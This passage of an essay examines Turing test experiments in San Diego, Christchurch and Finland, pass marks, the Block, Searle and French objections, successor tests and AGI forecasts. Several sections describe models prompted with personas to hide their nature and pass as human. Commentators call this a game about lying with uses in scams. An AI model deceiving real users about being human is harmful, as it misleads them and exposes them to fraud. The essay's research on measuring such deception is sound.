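Segersven and Henttonen also sorted the 178 verdicts on individual questions by the kind of evidence the judge had used. Judges who looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes or feelings, were right somewhat more often than wrong. Those who considered known weaknesses of language models may have done better still, but there were only 24 such verdicts and the effect was not quite significant. Judging by the language itself was the worst approach, with a ratio of −0.35, and half of the judges started with it. These categories are rough, since the two researchers initially disagreed on how to classify 39% of the verdicts.

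*Puhekieli*, or colloquial Finnish, misled the judges most. Sixteen judges cited it as a reason in a total of 23 verdicts, always as a sign of a human. Two of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In the researchers' example, a judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. The judge wrongly chose as human the respondent whose answer had a missing comma and the colloquial verb form *mee*. The other respondent had written in more standard Finnish and recommended buying Bitcoin at eighteen.

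The judges seem to have expected a language model to write like a textbook, but the model's prompt told it to use everyday expressions and avoid writing too perfectly, while many of the real people evidently wrote more carefully. In earlier imitation games between people, language was the most reliable clue because outsiders tend to slip up in the local way of speaking, but GPT-5.2 was fluent in it. A judge who treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of the machine would have been right in 15 of the 17 decided cases.

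As in San Diego, the judges had noticed a real difference but drew the opposite conclusion from it. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake when Zhao and colleagues asked it to find the human answer in each pair. It consistently favoured the longer answer, which was usually GPT-4's own, and did far worse than chance. This kind of error may be easy to correct once people learn about it. Finns who read about the experiment could stop treating slang as a sign of a human, and the same model with the same prompt might then fail.

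### Disputed passes before language models

Arguments about what counts as a pass are much older than language models. In 1990 the inventor Hugh Loebner set up the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test with a bronze medal for the most human-like program. At the first contest, in 1991, the program PC Therapist fooled five of its ten judges. Conversations then had to stick to a single topic chosen by the contestant, and PC Therapist's was "whimsical conversation", which suited a program that couldn't follow what the judges were saying.

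From 1994 a program could also win a silver medal and $25,000 by convincing half the judges. To win the gold medal and $100,000, it had to pass a test that included pictures and sound. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the organisers made the top prize harder partly because some chatbots were improving at the game without showing any real capacity for thought. No program ever won either medal. In later years, the closest to a pass was Elbot, which fooled three of the twelve judges in 2008, one judge short of the 30% that some people treated as the pass mark. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called the contest a publicity stunt and offered a prize to anyone who could stop it, and Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor.

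Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, came second in the Loebner Prize more than once. In 2012 it fooled 29% of the judges at a different contest. Two years later, at the Royal Society in London, it fooled ten out of thirty. In the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), the organisers declared this the first ever pass. Each judge had five pairs of five-minute chats, and each pair consisted of one chat with a human and one with one of five programs. Goostman's creator, Vladimir Veselov, explained that the boy could claim to know anything, but that at his age it was reasonable not to know everything.

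The result was rather fragile even by the organisers' own standard. The announcement set the pass mark at "more than 30%", so the program would have failed if it had fooled one judge fewer. A program that fools a quarter of judges on average will fool ten or more out of thirty about one time in five, and the organisers were testing five programs.

The scoring was also more generous than in San Diego. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, explain that judges could mark each hidden player as human, machine or "Unsure", and that being unsure about the machine counted as failing to identify it. Judges could also call both players human, even though they knew one was a machine. An expert on robotics did this after a chat in which Goostman answered a question about its weight with a story about its grandfather. In a forced choice, this judge would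 have had to choose between Goostman and a man who had answered the same question with his weight. Goostman's 33% is therefore not a win rate in the San Diego sense, and it might well have been lower under a forced choice.

Warwick and Shah, who organised the event, defend the 30% mark. They accept that Turing's sentence about an average interrogator reads more like a prediction, but argue that it should be enough guidance because it is the only place where he gave numbers for the test. But Wellyanto and colleagues point out that Turing's actual criterion was the comparison with the man and the woman. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan also disputed the pass, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. Warwick and Shah quote him as saying that the test can't have been passed because human-level AI is still a long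 way off. That reasoning seems backwards to me if the test is supposed to be evidence about how good AI is.

### Three pass marks

There are thus three possible pass marks. A machine might have to fool 30% of interrogators, as at the Royal Society, or 50%, as in San Diego. Or it might have to do as well as the men in Christchurch, who fooled their interrogators in 21 of 37 games (57%). The table applies each mark to four machines, ignoring statistical uncertainty for now.

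| Machine | Interrogators fooled | 30% | 50% | 57% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, Christchurch | 1 of 37 (3%) | fail | fail | fail |
| Eugene Goostman, London | 10 of 30 (33%) | pass | fail | fail |
| GPT-5 with persona, San Diego | 89 of 150 (59%) | pass | pass | pass |
| GPT-4.5 with persona, San Diego | 185 of 254 (73%) | pass | pass | pass |

Only Goostman's verdict depends on which of the three marks is used, so the argument over it is mostly about the rule. GPT-4.5 passes and GPT-4-Turbo fails by all three, so a reader can accept those verdicts without deciding what Turing meant. The disagreement between the Christchurch and San Diego experiments is about which machine, prompt and set-up gives a fair test, and more experiments could settle much of it.

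Other machines also pass some marks and miss others. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a two-party game in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with either a human or a bot. Players talking to a bot identified it correctly 60% of the time, so the bots fooled them 40% of the time, which is enough for the 30% mark but not for the 50% mark. In San Diego, LLaMa with a persona won 56% of its games at both game lengths, which is above 50% but just below the Christchurch men's score.

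In the Finnish experiment, whether GPT-5.2 reached 50% depends on how undecided judges are counted. It fooled 16 of 36, or 44%, but if undecided judges count as having failed to identify the machine, as they did for Goostman, the figure becomes 19 of 36, or 53%. Segersven and Henttonen avoided this problem by asking whether the verdicts differed significantly from guessing. But that test is very easy to pass when there are few judges. Suppose that all ten of the judges Goostman fooled had called it human. Its identification ratio would have been (20 − 10) / 30, or 0.33, which with thirty judges is not significantly different from zero (p is about 0.07), so Goostman would have passed the Finnish test. If even one of the ten had been unsure instead, it would have failed.

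The 57% mark looks the most faithful to Turing, but it is also the least certain of the three. It comes from only 37 games, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 71%. GPT-5 clears the mark, but four more correct verdicts would have put it below. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant difference between the men's score and 50%, and suggest that future experimenters could use 50% and skip the second game. That is sensible in practice, although 37 games can't show that the two marks are the same.

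The mark also comes from different players. The men in Christchurch played against fellow members of a New Zealand university in games of about 24 minutes, while GPT-5 played against Prolific workers in games of 15 minutes. How well a man can pass for a woman depends on what the interrogator asks and what both of them know about women's lives, so the mark could vary a lot from place to place. It isn't necessarily the strictest mark, either. If the Christchurch men had fooled only a quarter of their interrogators, Goostman would have beaten them.

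Even within the Christchurch experiment, the two games had different players. The researchers excluded computer science and philosophy students from the game against the machine, but more than half of the players in the game between a man and a woman studied computer or data science. The players in that game were also older, averaging 27 instead of 22. These differences hardly matter for GPT-4-Turbo, which lost by a wide margin, but they could decide the result for a machine that fools about half its interrogators. A proper test of Turing's criterion would need to draw the interrogators for both games from the same group.

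## Whether passing shows intelligence: Block's lookup machine

GPT-4.5 passed the San Diego test by all three pass marks, but that matters only if passing is evidence of intelligence. Turing said on the BBC in 1952 that whether a machine could pass was not the same question as whether it thinks, but was close enough for the discussion. The philosopher Ned Block disagreed. In 1981 he described a machine that would pass every time and, in his view, have no intelligence at all.

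### Every conversation stored in advance

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block strengthened Turing's idea before arguing that it still fails. He removed the human judges, who can be gullible or prejudiced against machines. In his version, a system is intelligent if it can give a sensible reply to anything anyone might type, including questions that nobody happens to ask.

Suppose a conversation lasts at most an hour. People can type only a limited amount in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies in character, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew sat her at a teletype. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next line.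 When the interrogator answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and repeats the process until the hour is up.

Such a machine always gives a sensible reply, but only by matching text against a list. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own intelligence.

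Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He ruled out only certain processes, such as looking up the answer. He did not require a machine to work like a human brain, and he was willing to call Martians with a very different psychology intelligent.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the machine is stupid. He imagines that scientists have a program that models a human mind, and that other software works out the program's reply to every possible conversation and stores the results in a table. This table would contain no puns written by programmers, and McDermott sees it as a faster version of the original program, so anyone who thinks the original has a mind can't simply dismiss the table. This is a good answer to Block's point about the programmers, but one could still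 say that all the thinking took place while the software was filling in the table, before the conversation began.

### How big the table would be

Block gave a rough estimate of the table's size. The psychologist George Miller had put the number of grammatical 20-word English sentences at about 10³⁰. Block supposed, quite arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

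(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A machine could use a smaller table by storing just one reply to each thing the interrogator could say, so that only the interrogator's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities. That table would still need (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, entries, far more than the number of atoms.

Block's machine would be too large to build even for shorter tests. In a typical five-minute San Diego chat, the interrogator sent about four messages. If each was one of Block's 10¹⁵ sentences, the table would need 10⁶⁰ entries, more than the roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms in the Sun. For the fifteen-minute games, in which the interrogator sent about eleven messages, it would need 10¹⁶⁵ entries.

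Block knew that nobody could build his machine, but replied that it only had to be conceivable. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a definition fails if it has even one absurd consequence. We could reject a definition of "life" that made paper clips alive without having a full theory of life. Block also speculated that the whole table might fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible.

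But Turing probably wasn't defining intelligence. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, read him as claiming only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the game thinks. An imaginary counterexample doesn't defeat that kind of claim, just as smoke is good evidence of fire even though we can imagine smoke without fire. If this reading is right, Block refuted a definition that Turing didn't give, and passing can still be evidence of intelligence because no real machine could pass in Block's way.

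The strength of that evidence depends on the test. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Graham Oppy and David Dowe argue that success should raise confidence in a machine's intelligence more when the games are long and numerous and the interrogators are skilled, and that later failures should lower it again. For an easier test, Block himself suggested a machine with only a small table and a set of tricks like ELIZA's. It would only have to converse as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. Such a machine might get through a few minutes of small talk, so a pass in a short, friendly chat is much weaker evidence than a pass after an hour of hard questions.

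### Why a language model is not a lookup table

LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed the San Diego test on Prolific, has 405 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. A lookup table for a four-message chat would need more than 10⁴⁸ entries for each parameter, so the model can store replies for at most a tiny fraction of possible conversations. Language models do memorise some passages of their training text, and many chats begin in similar ways, but most conversations are new within a few messages. The model therefore has to compute its replies from patterns that apply to many conversations.

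This removes Block's reason for calling the machine a toaster. He expected that if people ever built an intelligent machine, they would give it mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and he said that its intelligence would then be its own. A trained model is much closer to that description than to his lookup table. The model could still lack intelligence because, as Oppy and Dowe point out, ruling out one way of faking it leaves others. Block thought that real intelligence needs a certain "richness" of information processing, but admitted that he couldn't say exactly what that was.

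To some extent, a language model surely resembles the man with the two grandmasters, because it echoes the millions of people who wrote its training text. Its summary of a famous play may come nearly entirely from earlier summaries. But if an interrogator makes up a situation on the spot and asks what would happen next, the model may have nothing to copy. The San Diego interrogators seldom tested knowledge or reasoning, so their transcripts are not the best evidence of whether a model does more than echo.

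Another common dismissal is that these models only predict the next word. Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge professor, called them "just sequence prediction machines" at a Royal Society meeting covered in Paul Marks's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* (Communications of the ACM, 2025). That is a fair description of what a model outputs, but it leaves out how the model arrives at the prediction. One could predict the next line of a mathematical proof by remembering the proof or by working it out. Block's point was that the process matters, so people who agree with him need to study it before deciding whether the models are intelligent.

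### Searle's room and French's seagulls

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle raised an objection that applies to all programs, not just a peculiar one like Block's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his thought experiment. Searle imagines himself alone in a room. People slip Chinese characters under the door, and he follows a computer program by hand to work out which characters to send back. The people outside think somebody in the room speaks Chinese, but Searle understands none of it. He concluded that a program can make a computer appear to understand language but can't make it understand, and that the Turing test is therefore inadequate.

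Critics often answer that Searle is only one part of the system, and that any understanding belongs to the whole. Our intuitions about the whole may not be very reliable. Running LLaMa-3.1-405B takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word or piece of a word, so at one operation per second, Searle would need about 25,000 years to produce "hello". Searle could reply that speed is irrelevant to understanding. That may be true, but it's hard to be confident about what such a vast process would lack when we picture it as a man with a rule book.

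Oppy and Dowe point out that Searle's argument doesn't by itself count against the test. If no computer could ever hold a convincing conversation, no computer would pass without understanding, and the test would produce no false positives. This defence became harder to maintain in 2025, when GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version of the test. Someone who accepts Searle's argument now has to say that it passed without understanding the conversation.

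The psychologist Robert French had nearly the opposite worry. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he agreed with Turing that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but he objected that the test detects only human intelligence, shaped by a human culture. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Its philosophers can't define flight, so they certify something as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and hummingbirds would all fail this test.

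French's interrogators would expose a machine with questions that draw on unconscious associations. They might ask each witness to rate "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or dry leaves as a hiding place. They would first put the same questions to a sample of people, then judge the witness whose ratings came closer to the average to be the human. French thought a machine could match those ratings only if it had experienced the world as people do, by falling off bicycles and tasting strawberries. In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), he concluded that only a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy" of a human could pass.

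This prediction has held up poorly. Language models have no experience of falling off a bicycle, but people have written about it so often that many of the associations are available in text. Even a simple program that searched about 350 million web pages could answer a sample of French's questions appropriately. The questions are also less reliable than he hoped, since at least one of Oppy and Dowe thinks "Flugly" is a terrible name for a teddy bear because it sounds like a rude word from his student days. Still, an interrogator who prepared as French suggested might well identify today's models, because the San Diego interrogators had no polling data and software could tell the transcripts apart much better than they did.

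His seagull example is still a good reason not to conclude much from a *failure*, a point Turing accepted from the start. GPT-4-Turbo failed badly in Christchurch, and we can infer little from that about what it could do besides pass for a student.

### Three complaints that need different evidence

At the Royal Society's October 2025 meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, the speakers Marks quotes mostly wanted to retire the test. The computer scientist Alan Kay suggested that papers should have a half-life and that Turing's needed a short one. In Wolsky's summary of *AI language models killed the Turing test*, Elizabeth Gibney's report on the meeting for Nature, researchers likewise argued that the test had outlived its purpose.

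People who want to retire the test tend to treat three claims as one: that machines have passed it, that it never measured intelligence, and that it no longer helps to track progress. Each could be true without the others. A thermometer that has reached the top of its scale can't measure anything hotter, but it did measure temperature up to that point.

Whether machines have passed the Turing test is an empirical question, and some models have passed some versions. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, prefers to ask whether a system has consistently passed many such tests with many judges, because there is no single Turing test. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Models do well with ordinary people who are only chatting, but Rapaport thinks an expert who deliberately looks for weaknesses can still tell them from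 a person. The San Diego interrogators were in between, because they knew one witness was a machine but mostly made small talk.

People who argue that the test never measured intelligence often start with how easily humans are fooled. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, said at the anniversary meeting that Turing had overestimated human intelligence. Others brought up ELIZA, whose users in the 1960s sometimes asked to be alone with it. But those users weren't trying to tell a machine from a person. When interrogators in a San Diego study had to do that, they picked ELIZA as the human only 23% of the time.

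The persona prompt is better evidence for this complaint. It roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model's parameters, so the score evidently depends on a lot besides intelligence. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford complained that a machine would need to hide its inhuman talents and manage the impression it made, and that researchers would end up building "an artificial con artist". Prompting GPT-4.5 to play an introverted nineteen-year-old comes close to that. Yet ELIZA couldn't have used the persona prompt, because acting on a description of a character takes a fair amount of skill with language. Passing the test seems to require some real ability, but above that level the test is a poor measure of how much ability a machine has.

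This also makes the test bad at tracking progress, which seems to me the most convincing of the three complaints. Hayes and Ford said that the test could detect only complete success, and that a man who seemed unfeminine in 10% of what he said would almost always lose the original game. They overstated this a little. If each message has a 10% chance of giving the man away, he gets through four messages 66% of the time (0.9⁴) and eleven 31% of the time (0.9¹¹). A win rate therefore shows partial success, but it depends heavily on the length of the game.

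The results from San Diego don't rank the models sensibly either. GPT-4o scored slightly below ELIZA, and GPT-5 scored lower in its longer games than GPT-4.5 had in shorter ones. An earlier game in which ELIZA beat modern chatbots seems like a reason not to use the test to monitor progress, though Temtsin and colleagues cite it as an example of how the test could help do that. Ben Bergen, one of the San Diego researchers, told the university that AI can now answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" instead.

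Conceptions of intelligence have also shifted since Turing's day, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in Science in 2024. Fluent conversation may be ceasing to count as a sign of intelligence, as skill at chess did. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus worries about people who still treat it as one. According to Communications of the ACM, he told the meeting that society is placing massive bets on AGI being close, partly because language models arguably pass the Turing test, although he considers them "deeply flawed imitators".

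Hayes and Ford also thought that imitation was the wrong goal for AI research as a whole, and they compared it to early attempts at flight. Inventors spent centuries copying feathers and flapping wings. They made rapid progress only when they worked on lift and stability as separate problems, and the aeroplanes that resulted could not pass for birds. Language models complicate this comparison. They became broadly capable by being trained to continue human writing, which is a kind of imitation, and they hold conversations that Hayes and Ford thought might always be beyond computers. But nobody trained them mainly to win Turing's game, and they usually lose it unless they are told to adopt a persona.

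### What a pass is still good for

If the test measures how well a machine can pass for a person, it is still useful to anyone who needs to know that. Cameron Jones describes it as a game about lying, and says models seem to be really good at it. Bergen adds that plenty of people would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers, win votes or sell products. Temtsin and colleagues say there are no mature methods for measuring how well chatbots deceive people, and propose using the imitation game as a warning sign.

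The three-party test is a rather conservative warning sign, because its interrogators know that one witness is a machine and can compare it with a real person. The target of a scam usually has neither advantage. However, the test doesn't measure whether people would hand over money to the machine, and a model could be good at seeming human but bad at persuasion.

Jones and Bergen also see the test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. This matters even where nobody is committing fraud. For instance, researchers who pay people to answer online surveys want to know whether their respondents could be models. But people also rely on machines they know are machines. Rapaport gives the example of someone who accepts the AI overview at the top of a Google search as they would an expert's answer. He thinks the dangers of taking such answers at face value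 have nothing to do with whether the machine has passed a Turing test.

Temtsin and colleagues go further and want to use the test to help decide whether a system is AGI. For that purpose, French's seagull objection matters more than Block's question about the process, because a system could do most human jobs well and still be recognizable as a machine in conversation. A buyer who insisted on a pass might therefore reject the system they needed.

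### Tests meant to replace it

Some proposed successors keep the comparison with a person but broaden it. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's *Total Turing Test* requires a robot that responds as a person would to the physical world as well as to typed questions. The *Lovelace Test*, which Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in 2001, drops the comparison. A program passes if it reliably produces something that its designers can't explain from its design and stored knowledge. Oppy and Dowe object that nobody can explain the output of any long program in complete detail, and the problem is much worse with a neural network. If "explain" means tracing every step, nearly every language model would pass.

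In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI, proposed a test in which a machine has a few months to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform. It would have to research what people want to buy, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate a contract and run the marketing, with a human stepping in only for things like approving a bank account. A chatbot could not pass through conversational skill alone. But most people would fail too, and a machine might succeed through luck or by cheating its customers, so a single success would need careful checking.

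Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, proposed the Turing-AGI Test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the candidate. The judge might train it as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and respond to feedback. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

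Ng's test keeps the best feature of Turing's, an examiner who can ask for anything, and gives the machine no reason to fake typos or hide its skill at arithmetic. Developers can't tune a model to the questions in advance, as they can with a fixed benchmark. The test also checks whether the machine can both learn a job and do it, which covers Voss's idea of general intelligence and Gubrud's. The drawback is the time it takes. Jones and Bergen ran more than a thousand games in their five-minute experiments, and a thousand trials of three days each would take more than eight years if one judge ran them one after another.

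## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet and forecasting questions that use a Turing test

People who bet on a Turing test need a clear pass or fail, while researchers can publish a win rate and leave readers to interpret it. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the test by 2029. They placed it through the Long Now Foundation, a charity that promotes long-term thinking. Kapor's prediction is the title of the bet's page, Kapor and Kurzweil's *By 2029 no computer – or "machine intelligence" – will have passed the Turing Test* (2002). The money goes to the Kurzweil Foundation if a computer passes before the end of 2029, and otherwise to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group Kapor co-founded.

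### What the two men expected

Kapor's main argument was that a computer that learned by reading would miss most of what people learn from experience, through their bodies, senses and feelings, because nobody writes it down. He could imagine a machine with a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admissions exam, but he thought a smart judge would expose it by asking about distinctly human matters. He also pointed to AI's history of overconfidence, such as the 1980s boom in "expert systems", which turned out to work only in narrow subjects.

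Kurzweil based his prediction on exponential growth in computing. He estimated the brain's capacity at 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 operations a second, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that before 2020. He expected scientists to develop the software by working out how each region of the brain functions, perhaps with scanners the size of blood cells, and then copying its methods. The machine would finish learning by reading all human literature. Kurzweil agreed with Kapor that emotion was the hardest part, but he saw responding well to emotion as one more thing the brain does, so he thought a machine could learn to do it.

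Neither Kurzweil nor Kapor described anything much like a language model. Kurzweil expected developers to draw on brain scans and thought of reading as later schooling for the machine. Developers skipped the scans and use reading to teach a model language itself, so if Kurzweil wins, he will have been right about the date partly for the wrong reasons.

Kapor's argument has held up less well. In San Diego, questions about human experiences were among the least effective at telling people from machines, which suggests that people have written down more about such experiences than he thought. The Finnish judges who looked for memories, tastes and feelings did somewhat better, but both groups had far less time than the bet allows its judges.

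### Three judges, three foils and a computer

Kurzweil drew up the rules in consultation with Kapor and published them as *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or name someone who will, and those two members choose a neutral third. The committee then picks three judges and three "human foils". The foils are people the judges don't know, and they compete with the computer to seem human.

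Each of the three judges chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A full session has at least three trials. All the candidates may make up their life stories, so the rules would allow a persona prompt.

The computer has to meet two conditions. First, the judges vote on whether each candidate is human or machine, and at least two of the three must call the computer human. Second, each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the foils.

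The ranking is the harder condition. Suppose the judges can't tell the computer from the humans, so each judge ranks the candidates at random and calls the lowest one the machine. The computer would win the vote 84% of the time (27/32) but pass the ranking only 56% of the time (9/16). Under these assumptions, any computer that passes the ranking also wins the vote, so its chance of passing a trial is 56%.

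Kurzweil didn't specify how many of the three or more trials the computer must pass. In a session of three, this perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of passing at least one trial, a 59% chance of passing at least two and an 18% chance of passing all three. The committee can settle this when it writes the detailed procedures, but should do so before anyone sees the results, because the choice could easily decide who wins.

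The rules also require the judges and foils to be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through "the use of an external computer". This requirement matters more now than it did in 2002. A judge presumably couldn't paste a transcript into GPTZero, the detector that did much better than people on the San Diego transcripts. If the committee reads the rule very strictly, it may struggle to find judges in 2029 who don't rely on AI in daily life.

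### How the experiments measure up

The table compares the bet's rules with the fifteen-minute San Diego games and with the experiments in Christchurch and Finland.

| Rule of the bet | San Diego (GPT-5) | Christchurch (GPT-4-Turbo) | Finland (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, and the computer may invent a life story | yes | yes | yes |
| Two hours with each candidate | 15 minutes for both | no limit; 14 minutes on average | no limit; 30–100 minutes for both |
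| Three humans and one computer | one human | one human | one human |
| At least two of three judges call the computer human | 59% chose it | 3% chose it | 44% chose it |
| The computer ranks level with or above two humans | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking |
| The bet's committee picks the judges | no | no | no |

None of these experiments had two-hour interviews, three foils, a ranking or the committee's approval. Interrogators in the shorter San Diego games judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, which is above two thirds. But they had to choose between one person and one machine, while the bet's judges vote on each candidate separately.

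The difference in time is probably the most important. A San Diego interrogator who split fifteen minutes equally between two chats had seven and a half minutes for each, so the bet allows sixteen times as long. At the same pace, a two-hour interview would contain about 350 messages. The machine would have to remember everything it had made up about itself, because the judge could return to any of it an hour later. Kurzweil conceded that having to invent a life makes the computer's task harder than that of the human foils, who can describe their own.

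### An open bet with no test in sight

As of December 2026 the bet is still open, and there is no sign that anyone has held an official session. Kurzweil or any other committee member may call one at any time, but whoever does so before 2029 must pay for it or raise the money. The foundation can also refuse to hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. Kurzweil therefore has little reason to hurry, since models are improving and he loses nothing by waiting. When the organisers of the 2014 London contest announced that Eugene Goostman had passed, he declined to claim victory and called such announcements premature.

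Matthew Barnett (2020) turned the bet into a question on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts: *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* In late October 2025, the forecasters gave this an 85% chance. But on another Metaculus question, about when an AI would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the median answer was May 2029, which implies only a little more than a 50% chance before 2030. Different people answered the two questions, but the word "informed" may also explain part of the gap, since the bet doesn't require judges who know anything about AI.

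People also bet on the outcome at Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Traders have put Kurzweil's chances at 60% in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, where only an announcement from the Long Now Foundation counts. In *AGI When?*, another Manifold market, traders said that nobody seemed to be planning a test before 2029 and that Kurzweil or Kapor might concede.

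### Two lists of conditions on Metaculus

The best-known forecasts of AGI come from two other Metaculus questions, and both include a Turing test. The older one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, dates from January 2020 and is credited to a user called Anthony. The other omits the word "weakly" and has harder conditions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* copies those conditions. Both Metaculus questions require a single system to meet every condition.

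| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | one of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal | two hours, adversarial, with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | at least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | the 75th percentile in SAT maths, from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems, at the first attempt |
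| Games or robotics | all 24 rooms of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assembling a detailed model car from written instructions |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. "Adversarial" means that the organisers tell the judges to ask difficult questions and try to identify the machine.

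Today's models can meet the written conditions on the first list. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open mathematical problems by October 2026, so school maths is no obstacle, and Winograd schemas stopped being hard for language models years ago. The exam and programming conditions on the second list also look within reach. But the model car condition requires a robot as well as a good chatbot, and nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated a system that meets it.

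The 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* is an odd remaining test. Programs that learn by trial and error used to get stuck in it because they could play for a long time without scoring. Some forecasters suspect that existing systems could already explore it fast enough, but the same system would have to demonstrate this and pass the other tests. One trader in another Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, bet against it because of this game and the requirement for a unified system.

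The Turing test is probably the bigger obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can look for whatever the machine does badly, while an exam's questions are fixed. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the Loebner condition as requiring reasonably well-informed judges who try hard to catch the machine, and few of the San Diego interrogators fit that description. The contest ended in 2019, so nobody can win the medal itself any more.

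Few people have much reason to organise a replacement. The Turing test had largely fallen out of use as a formal benchmark years earlier, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an article from CHIA, a Cambridge University centre for AI research. An AI company has better ways to impress customers than paying experts to question a chatbot that pretends to be human.

But neither question strictly needs an official contest. The harder one can also resolve if developers credibly state that their system meets the conditions, or if a panel of the question's author and two AI experts decides that it does. Both questions were still open as of the latest available forecasts, between July and October 2026.

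Some people doubt that meeting the easier list would show general intelligence. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical developer who trains GPT-5 specifically on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The resulting single system could do all three but might be no better at anything else. The example leaves out the Turing test, which is much harder to prepare for because a judge can ask about anything. The Turing test therefore does the most to make the list a test of generality, though it is also the most awkward condition to check.

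### Forecasts that moved away as AI improved

In early 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in about 2051. That date follows from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which reported that the median had since moved about 25 years earlier, to January 2026. The median was once as early as October 2025. The later medians in the table come from saved copies of Metaculus pages, except for the February 2026 figure, which comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

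| Date of forecast | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2026 | – |
| Mid-2025 | February 2027 | – |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| About June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| July–October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

From early 2025 to mid-2026, the expected date of weakly general AI moved about two years later, even though AI was beating most forecasts over much the same period. Todd, for example, was more optimistic than most and expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The actual score was 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics, in about 2054. According to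 Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

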